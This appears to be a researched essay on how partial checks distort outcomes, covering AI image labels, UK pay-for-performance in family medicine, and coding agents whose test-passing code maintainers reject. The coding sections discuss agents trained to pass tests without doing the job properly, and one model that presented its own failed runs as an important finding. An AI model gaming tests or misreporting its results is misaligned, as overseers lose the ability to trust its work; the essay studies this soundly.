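*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in Germany. It showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half with authentic photographs and half with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered the rating of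 an AI image by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019. The rise for unlabelled images was about a fifth of the fall for labelled ones, compared with about a third for headlines.

Belief in unlabelled authentic photographs rose by 0.024, a statistically significant increase that did no harm because the events in them had happened. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not establish that the two increases differed, and they describe the study as too small to settle the question. They also warn against judging the side effect only by its size relative to the main effect, because even a small increase in belief could add up across the many images that labels miss.

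A third experiment shows that the problem would remain even if platforms labelled every AI image. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge 24 posts. Some posts used AI images and others used human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts of each kind.

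Labels helped people recognise false claims with AI images (84.9%, up from 82.1%). But they also made people worse at recognising false claims with human-made images, and more likely to reject true claims with AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Many seem to have treated "AI-generated" as meaning "false", and the lack of a label as meaning "true". Readers who do this are more likely to believe an old photograph with an invented caption, because even a perfect AI-labelling system would leave it unlabelled.

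Höltervennhoff and colleagues also report that people rejected false claims with AI images less often when some of those images lacked their label. They take this as a sign that people read the missing label as evidence of truth. However, they compared these people with a group that saw a label on every AI image, so the result could reflect the loss of the warning. Showing an implied truth effect for these images would require comparing the ones that missed their label with the same images in the group that saw no labels.

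People do not always take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Those who believed their image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, whether or not they were right. If suspicion of this kind spreads, a missing label may reassure people less, which will hurt honest photographers.

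Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing the counterpart of the "TRUE" stamp, a label such as "Human-made" on authentic images. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, YouTube already displays a similar label, "Captured with a camera", in a video's description when embedded data confirm where the footage came from. But taking a screenshot of an image removes such data, so many authentic pictures would not qualify for a label. Those that did could still appear beside a false claim, and a reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" may well take "Captured with a camera" to mean "true".

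## Health care: paying doctors for only part of their work

A check that decides how much people earn can change the work they do, whereas a label on a headline can change what readers believe but not the headline itself. Health care offers some of the best evidence on this kind of partial checking, because many payers reward doctors for specific tasks and pay nothing extra for the rest.

### A worker with two tasks

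The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) illustrated the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills tested.

A small version of their model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a doctor puts effort x into work that the payer can measure and effort y into work that it cannot. The doctor cares about both kinds of work and values a unit of either at 1. The payer adds a bonus of w for each unit of x. Effort is tiring, at a cost of ½(x² + y²) + ½xy, so the doctor chooses x and y to maximise

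x + y + wx − ½(x² + y²) − ½xy

The last term makes the tasks compete, because the more the doctor does of one, the more tiring an extra unit of the other becomes. At the best choice, a little more of either task would cost exactly what it is worth to the doctor:

x + ½y = 1 + w

y + ½x = 1

Without a bonus, both efforts are 0.67. A bonus of 0.5 raises x to 1.33 and lowers y to 0.33. The bonus appears only in the first equation, but it also affects y because, in the second equation, y falls by half a unit for every extra unit of x.

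Without the ½xy term, the tasks would be independent and the bonus would not change y. If the term had the opposite sign, the tasks would be complements, so work on one would make the other easier. For example, a doctor who has called a patient in for a blood-pressure reading can ask about other problems with little extra effort.

| How the tasks interact | Efforts without a bonus | Efforts with a bonus of 0.5 |
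|---|---|---|
| They compete (+½xy) | x = 0.67, y = 0.67 | x = 1.33, y = 0.33 |
| They are independent | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1.5, y = 1 |
| They are complements (−½xy) | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 2.67, y = 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, a weak bonus can be better than a strong one. In the first row, the bonus adds 0.67 units of x and removes 0.33 units of y. If patients benefit twice as much from a unit of y, they gain nothing overall, while the doctor's cost of effort rises from 0.67 to 1.17. More generally, if a unit of x is worth B₁ to patients and a unit of y is worth B₂, the bonus that gives the payer and the doctor the largest combined benefit is

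w = B₁ − ½B₂

This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula applied to the example, assuming the payer measures x perfectly. If the measure is noisy and the doctor dislikes an uncertain income, the best bonus is closer to zero. If the tasks are complements, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the payer should offer more than x alone is worth.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a more extreme case, in which workers care only about their total effort, not how they divide it. Any bonus for x then draws all their effort away from y. If the job is worthless without some y, a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested this as a reason homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since the builders might save time by taking less care. The argument assumes that people do some work without a bonus, as the doctor in the example does.

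Their other remedy was to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Neither remedy is needed if the tasks are complements, but one cannot tell from the theory in advance which tasks are complements.

### Britain's list of paid indicators

In April 2004, the United Kingdom began one of the largest tests of such payments. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) linked up to a quarter of family doctors' income to a list of indicators, 76 of them clinical. Most clinical indicators covered a measurement or treatment for patients with a particular chronic disease. For most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it provided the care to 40% of eligible patients, and nothing more once it passed an upper threshold.

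The boundary between paid and unpaid work could be arbitrary. A practice earned points for testing the cholesterol of patients with coronary heart disease, but not for doing the same test on patients with narrowed arteries in their legs.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, compared paid and unpaid care to test whether doctors neglected the unpaid work. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to calculate how often doctors provided 42 kinds of care, 23 paid and 19 unpaid. Quality was already improving before the scheme began in 2004, so simply comparing before and after would have overstated the scheme's effect. They therefore projected the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with the actual rates in the first and third years of payment.

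| Care | Gap from trend, year 1 | Gap from trend, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, the paid care improved sharply and the unpaid care stayed close to its trend. By the third year, both kinds of unpaid care were significantly below trend. Much of the gain in paid care had also disappeared, perhaps because most practices had passed the upper thresholds in the first year and had no financial reason to improve further.

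Although unpaid measurement was below trend, it still rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years, more than paid measurement did. The shortfall therefore depends on how fast it would have risen without the scheme. Doctors tested the blood glucose of 25% of patients with high blood pressure in 2000–01 and 46% two years later. The projection for 2006–07 was 91%, and the actual figure was 78%. Such a steep rise might have slowed anyway as practices ran out of patients who were easy to test.

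Some of the paid indicators suggest that unpaid care would have fallen below its projections even without the payments. Five of the 17 paid measurements were also significantly below their projections by the scheme's third year, which is hard to blame on neglect. Doran and colleagues tested their method on the three years of data from before the scheme, using the first two to predict the third, and the errors were small. But that test predicted only one year ahead, and the comparison for 2006–07 required predicting four. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices to compare with. There is strong evidence that paid care did better than unpaid care, but weaker evidence that payment harmed unpaid care.

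Later research has not settled the question. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. They report that indicators never tied to payment were a median of 1.9 points below trend after three years, but all 19 of these indicators come from Doran and colleagues' study.

All 19 were also things doctors enter in a patient's record. The model's y includes work that the record doesn't show, such as listening to a patient or noticing an unrelated problem. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which many practice staff felt that the indicators had drawn attention away from patients' own concerns. They also cite a study in which patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the scheme began. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* warns of a similar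 imbalance between diseases, since blood-sugar control in diabetes is easier to measure than the quality of mental health care.

### What happened when the payments stopped

If doctors provide some care partly because they are paid for it, they should provide less of it when the payments stop. In 2014, England removed the payments for some indicators of care quality. Minchin, Roland and colleagues followed 12 of these indicators at 2,819 practices, and all 12 fell within a year (*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, 2018). Six indicators that kept their payments changed little.

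The size of the fall depended heavily on how the care was recorded. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, but doctors may have kept giving much of this advice without recording it. Thyroid tests, which are recorded automatically, also fell by 12 points, so some of the decline in care was real. That decline was not necessarily harmful. Andrew Green of the GP Committee, which represents family doctors, argued in the trade publication Pulse that some of the yearly checks had not been needed every year.

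Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in the two countries. After three years, ten were significantly lower in Scotland than expected from its earlier trend and the changes in England.

| Care in Scotland | Difference after three years |
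|---|---|
| Care plan recorded for serious mental illness | −40.2 points |
| Foot screening recorded for diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure controlled in patients with high blood pressure | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the loosest target in diabetes | −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination in coronary heart disease | −3.2 (not significant) |

Again, the largest falls were in care that doctors recorded by ticking a box. Doctors also have some choice in how they record blood-pressure readings, because they can type them as free text, which the indicator does not count. They have less choice with laboratory results and prescriptions, where the falls were small. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on the care itself.

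In the model, a doctor who loses the bonus goes back to their original efforts. Real practices may have fallen further. For 14 groups of similar indicators, Ho and colleagues found that introducing payment raised performance by a median of 1.4 points after three years, while removing it lowered performance by 3.9. One possible reason is that payment had eroded the doctors' own motivation, which the model holds fixed at 1. But the two figures have different baselines, because Ho and colleagues measured the gain against an already rising trend and the loss against performance that had levelled off.

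Payments can also work when they are reintroduced. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) found that the uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use checks among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payment stopped, and again when it resumed.

The withdrawals could have been a good test of whether paid work was crowding out unpaid work. If it was, the unpaid work should have recovered once the payments ended. Scotland abolished the scheme partly to give doctors more time for patients. But it kept collecting data for only some of the old indicators, so Morales and colleagues could not see whether doctors used the time for anything else.

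### Unpaid care that improved

Other studies found that the payments also improved care that they did not cover. Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2010), in *Record rewards*, studied how often 315 practices recorded risk factors between 2000 and 2006. In the groups of patients that the scheme targeted, recording of unpaid risk factors rose by 10.9 points, with no obvious sign that doctors had diverted effort from other work. The average practice earned £20,500 for 410 extra paid records, or £50 each. Counting the unpaid records too, Sutton and colleagues put the cost at £25 per record, which implies about one extra unpaid record for every extra paid one.

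*Quality of Clinical Primary Care and Targeted Incentive Payments* (Steel, Maisey and colleagues, 2007) found a similar pattern between 2003 and 2005. Achievement rose from 75% to 91% on indicators that earned doctors payments. It rose from 53% to 64% on unpaid indicators for the same diseases, but only from 35% to 36% for diseases outside the scheme.

These results suggest that unpaid work benefits from being done in the same visit as paid work. A nurse who has called in a diabetic patient for a paid blood test can record the patient's weight in a few seconds, but a patient with arthritis needs a separate appointment. Doran and colleagues were less likely to see this benefit because they excluded patients from an unpaid indicator if doctors were paid for the same activity under another of the patient's diseases.

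Unpaid care can still fall short when it shares a visit with paid care, however. Four of Doran and colleagues' unpaid indicators were blood tests for patients with heart disease or high blood pressure, which the scheme covered, and all four were below trend by the third year. The studies' findings may differ partly because of their methods. Steel and colleagues compared two years without allowing for an earlier trend, so care that was already improving quickly would look like a benefit of the scheme. Sutton and colleagues' data end in 2006, a year before Doran and colleagues found their shortfall.

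Whether the two tasks use the same procedure may matter more. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* followed patients in a single-payer health system for longer. An unpaid outcome that doctors treated in much the same way as the paid ones improved, but one that needed different treatment showed no improvement or decline.

Tasks compete for staff time when there is none to spare, but may stop competing once a practice has hired more people. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, studied changes made to the scheme in 2011, after practices had spent years adding nurses. The payer cut or tightened the rewards for a group of indicators and left 41 others unchanged. If the tasks competed, practices should have moved effort to the unchanged indicators.

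To separate this from other changes, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández compared practices just below the upper thresholds with practices that had just reached them. Practices that have just reached a threshold have little reason to adjust their effort when pay for something else changes slightly. The method worked for 25 of the 41 indicators. After the cuts, the practices below the threshold did worse on five of the 25, including one each for asthma and diabetes, as one would expect if the tasks were complements. They did not do significantly better on any. Because all 25 indicators covered paid tasks, the result shows that paid tasks can support each other when there are enough staff, but it does not show how paid work affected the work that no one counted.

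### Neglect and learning in the same hospitals

Payment can help some unpaid work and harm other unpaid work at the same time. In October 2008, hospitals in north-west England began to earn bonuses for their care of a few conditions, including heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, studied emergency patients with 50 other conditions. They compared these patients' deaths within 30 days, which are harder to misrecord than lifestyle advice, with those in the rest of England.

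Mortality was 0.32 percentage points higher than expected among patients whose doctors had no contact with the scheme, either directly or through colleagues in their specialty. The rate before the scheme was about 6.5%. These doctors had no bonus-earning patients to distract them, so Britteon and colleagues inferred that the hospitals had diverted shared resources, such as equipment or treatment facilities. When doctors did treat patients in the scheme, mortality among their other patients was 0.008 percentage points lower for each scheme patient they saw per quarter, probably because they applied what they had learned from the scheme to those patients too.

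If the estimates are taken at face value, the two effects cancel when a doctor has about 40 bonus-earning patients per quarter, ignoring anything the doctor learned from colleagues. Doctors in the north-west sample averaged 33, and the overall rise in deaths was small and not statistically significant. Hospitals were not assigned to the scheme at random, and the estimate assumes that each additional patient taught a doctor as much as the last. An average over all patients would have hidden both effects. Most of the other patients had doctors with little or no exposure to the scheme, so these patients had the least to gain from what their doctors' colleagues were learning.

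## Coding agents: code that passes the tests and is still rejected

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project's files, edit them and run programs. Companies train these agents by using a reward to adjust the model, and the reward often comes from automated tests. A test runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a computer can grade thousands of attempts without human help.

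In reinforcement learning, a coding agent attempts each task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed the tests more likely in future. Once the agent is in use, a company can have it write several versions of a change and keep one that passes. Buyers also compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, usually graded by tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

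Tests can miss several kinds of fault. They may not include the input on which the new code fails, or may not run the part of the software that the change damaged. Better tests can catch these faults. But code that behaves correctly may still go against a preference that nobody wrote down, or be too convoluted for the next programmer to change safely, and tests of the software's behaviour do not detect either problem.

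### Maintainers review code that passed

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. For each fix, the agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the agent's change passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed and certain tests that succeeded before still do. All of these tests come from the test files that the original programmers edited for their fix, so a change can break something elsewhere and still pass.

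In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on a review of such code by maintainers, the programmers who look after an open-source project and decide which proposed changes to merge. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had already merged all 47.

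METR treated that 68% as the most a model could be expected to achieve and scaled the results to it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR's counts imply that the maintainers accepted between 35% and 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

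Fussiness over final details does not explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes were rated at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that reached 80% as a success, the AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbosity or not following the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code, or because it did not properly fix the reported problem even though it passed the tests written to check the fix. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. We would expect this if training had improved the checked part of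 the work first. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

The comparison with human code is uneven because each model had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work in response to reviews. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The changes were small (the human ones averaged about 17 lines), and the newest model tested dates from September 2025. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated the share of these models' code that maintainers would accept without revision, but it does not show how large the gap is for models released since.

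### Whether the gap grew

METR also estimated that test scores rose faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year. METR considers this weak evidence because the estimate depends heavily on which models and projects it includes.

| Data used | Growth of the gap, points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
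| scikit-learn project only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx project only | 21.4 | 7.6 |

Even a reliable increase in the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance would not mean that the code passing the tests was getting worse. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and the newest on 63. If maintainers had rejected the same share of passing changes from every model, the gap would have doubled along with the test scores, from about 14 points to about 29 after adjustment. It would have grown by roughly 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found. METR's data therefore fit the simpler explanation that newer models passed more tests while maintainers remained about as willing to accept the code that passed.

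### Tests that reject good code, and tests that never ran

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified also had the opposite fault and rejected correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% the year before. Some tests required a specific function name that the description did not give, and others checked for features it did not mention.

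False alarms like these can also distort the choice between models. A model that saw the original fix during training may have learned the required name, which a model working only from the description would have to guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting them. The research group Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

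OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers and AI investigators disagreed most about this fault, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the AI investigators in 4.1%. It is probably harder to find than tests that reject good code, because it doesn't produce failed attempts for an auditor to examine.

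Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found an extreme case of partial checking while repeating an earlier study of AI models as code reviewers. That study used pairs of short programs, one labelled correct and one faulty. For the many programs taken from the Mostly Basic Programming Problems collection, each test was a function containing three assertions, which stop the program if a result is wrong. The study's released code defined this function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. Once Farrag made the assertions run, all the faulty programs failed, as did 26 of the 533 listed as correct.

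Checking this code's results on correct programs could not reveal the fault, as with the release gate that passed because its checks had not run. Running the code on a program known to be wrong would have exposed the fault.

### Grading what the tests leave out

Some newer benchmarks are designed to cover more of what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Ordinary tests check the software's behaviour, automatic rules limit which files a change may touch, and a language model judges the quality of the code against written instructions. If the agent writes its own tests, FrontierCode can run them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A change that violates any essential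 criterion scores zero.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines directly to the same destination. A user would see no difference, and a test of the program's output would not detect one. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the first line would go to the new destination and the rest to the old one.

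Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, even when the request mentions only one place.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
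| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These six models scored within about ten points of each other on the older version but are spread over 28 points on the new one. Models with similar scores on the older version therefore performed very differently under stricter grading. The wider criteria may not be the main reason for the larger spread, because the tasks are also bigger. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, and Epoch AI reviewed *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

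The better a language model judges code, the further it can extend a check's coverage. Farrag had six models review short Python and Java programs, and they accepted only about 1% of the faulty ones. When asked for a simple verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those turned out to be faulty too, so the models had evidently found errors that the tests missed. Further checks exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the study's own audit, and correcting the labels lowered the false rejection rate to 3.7%.

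These were short programs with explicit requirements, so the result does not show that models can judge whether code will be easy to maintain. Acting on a false rejection can also break working code. When the reviewers rejected correct programs and proposed fixes, 35 of 121 fixes failed the tests or did not run.

Agents seem to be less reliable at checking their own work on longer tasks. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution, but detected only 61% of the incorrect ones. When an agent's own check found no error, the solution was correct just 52% of the time. Passing the check was still some evidence that a solution was correct, because the study's averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were.

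### Choosing the best of 16

Maintainers rejected many of the changes that passed the tests, but this does not show that selecting code for passing tests makes its other qualities worse. That depends on how the qualities that tests can check are related to the ones they cannot.

Suppose an agent writes 16 versions of a change and a company keeps the one that scores best on the qualities it can check. Let C be a version's checkable quality and U its unchecked quality, each measured in standard deviations from the agent's average. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is ρ, then

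U = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E stands for everything that affects U but is unrelated to C. Choosing by C leaves E at its average of zero. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect to gain 1.77 in C and 1.77ρ in U.

| | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in checkable quality | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
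| Gain in unchecked quality if ρ = 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| If ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If ρ = −0.3 | −0.31 | −0.53 | −0.97 |

The sign of the correlation matters more than its exact size. If it is positive, stronger selection improves the unchecked qualities too, though by less. If it is zero, checkable quality improves without any loss of unchecked quality. If it is negative, stronger selection makes the unchecked qualities worse, though the result may still be better overall. With ρ at −0.3, selection does net harm only if a unit of unchecked quality is worth more than about 3.3 times a unit of checkable quality.

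Many tests only pass or fail a change, which selects less strongly than ranking the versions would. If half of the versions pass and the company keeps any one of them, checkable quality rises by 0.80. Unchecked quality rises by 0.48 if its correlation with checkable quality is 0.6, and falls by 0.24 if the correlation is −0.3. Writing more versions hardly changes these figures, because the company has no way to choose among those that pass.

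The relevant correlation between tested and untested quality is the one across versions of the same change by the same agent. Comparing different agents can be misleading, because a more capable agent may do better on both even if, among its own attempts, the versions that pass the most tests are also the most convoluted.

Training complicates the calculation further because it does more than select from a fixed set of attempts. It can make rare kinds of attempt common, including ones that pass a test without doing the job properly. The correlation could then start positive and turn negative during training. In the medical experiment described earlier, training on a rubric made answers more complete but less relevant and less accurate.

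### The case that skill carries over

The optimistic view is that the qualities tests check and the ones they miss depend on the same skill, so improving one should also improve the other. To pass demanding tests in a large project, an agent has to understand how the project fits together, which should also help it reuse existing code and avoid damaging other parts. METR's results are compatible with this view, since maintainers seem to have remained about as willing to accept code that passed the tests while the models' test scores doubled.

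Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The score rose by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gain did not shrink under version 2.0's stricter criteria.

SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on the older version but fell behind both on the newer one. Kimi K3's score fell by almost exactly the same amount between the versions, so the weakness was probably there before Cognition's training, not caused by training SWE-2 too narrowly. The comparison supports carry-over only if the training did not reward the qualities that FrontierCode grades. Cognition wrote FrontierCode and trained SWE-2, so it could have rewarded those qualities directly.

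Whether skill carries over to other tasks may also depend on how the model learns. Luo and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate a stronger one. When the stronger model demonstrated whole solutions, the smaller models improved on the kind of task they had practised but became markedly worse on SWE-bench Verified. In another version, the smaller model first produced a solution, and the stronger one then showed how to check and repair it. Luo and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations. The smaller models then improved more on the practised tasks and avoided the marked loss on SWE-bench Verified. However, tests grade both sets of tasks, so the experiment shows skill carrying over only between tested tasks, not to qualities that no test covers.

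### The case for a widening gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most evaluations of whether it can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. In their first open-ended trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

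The strongest version of this view does not require models to get worse at anything. Jason Wei's rule of thumb is that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. If so, scores on graded tasks will improve faster than other abilities, even as those also improve. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker on these than on coding and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

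Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran as written, so checking that it ran without errors would not have revealed the mistake.

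*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the paper's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ greatly on work that benchmarks do not cover. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about using them to grade open-ended tasks.

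These results show that a gap exists, but showing that it is widening would require measuring both kinds of task in the same way over time. It is unclear from the two Epoch rounds whether the gap is widening or narrowing. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's stayed the same. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down and makes progress on this kind of work look slower than it is.

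A better experiment to address the dispute would train copies of one model with different rewards, some based on tests alone and others also on maintainers' judgement. Other maintainers could then compare the copies' code with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which code. If the copies trained only on tests wrote code that was harder to maintain than the original's, the correlation between passing tests and maintainability would be negative under that training.

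Some economists expect a gap even if skill carries over well, because the cost of having AI do work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on people's time. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap". Suppose a change to a program costs $10 to write and $20 to review. If the cost of writing falls to $1, review goes from two thirds of the total to 95%, and skipping review becomes the main way left to save money.

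This is a model rather than a measurement, and its conclusion depends on verification remaining expensive. Verification can become cheaper when the same criteria are reused. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, but their criteria can grade any number of attempts at little extra cost. Writing such criteria makes sense for a benchmark or a training task, which many models will attempt thousands of times. It may not make sense for a company that needs a change only once, because writing the criteria would cost far more than having a programmer read the code.

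## Code review and fact-checking: people who oversee AI with AI help

Programmers now often have an AI's comments to read when they review a change. The programmer must decide whether to accept the whole change, although the AI has checked only part of it. Fact-checkers are in a similar position when an AI has already researched a claim. In both settings, researchers have compared people with and without this help.

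### Starting from the AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs in Java or Python. The researchers had added 48 faults to the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Some reviews started from scratch, and some started from a review that ChatGPT had written with GPT-4. Others started from an ideal review that listed every added fault, which the researchers falsely presented as AI-written. The analysis used 24 reviews of each kind.

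| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the ideal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied at the start (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Added faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

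Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, presumably an average of the shares for each review. The final reviews were longer but no better at catching the serious faults. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the faults added to the code an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other findings 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

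The paper does not report what share of the faults missed by ChatGPT the developers then found, but a rough estimate is possible. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the added faults on average, and the final reviews identified 50%. If the developers kept all the faults that ChatGPT had correctly flagged, they found only eight of every 58 it had missed, or 14%. If they kept 89% of the flagged faults, they found about 22% of the missed ones. These estimates combine an average with a median, so they could be some way off.

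Even if the 14% figure is accurate, it does not prove that the list made anyone careless. If the developers who started from scratch were equally good at finding the faults that ChatGPT caught and those it missed, they found half of the missed ones, and the list made developers much worse at finding these. But if they found everything that ChatGPT caught, they found only 14% of the faults it missed, and the list had no such effect. The truth is probably in between. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check.

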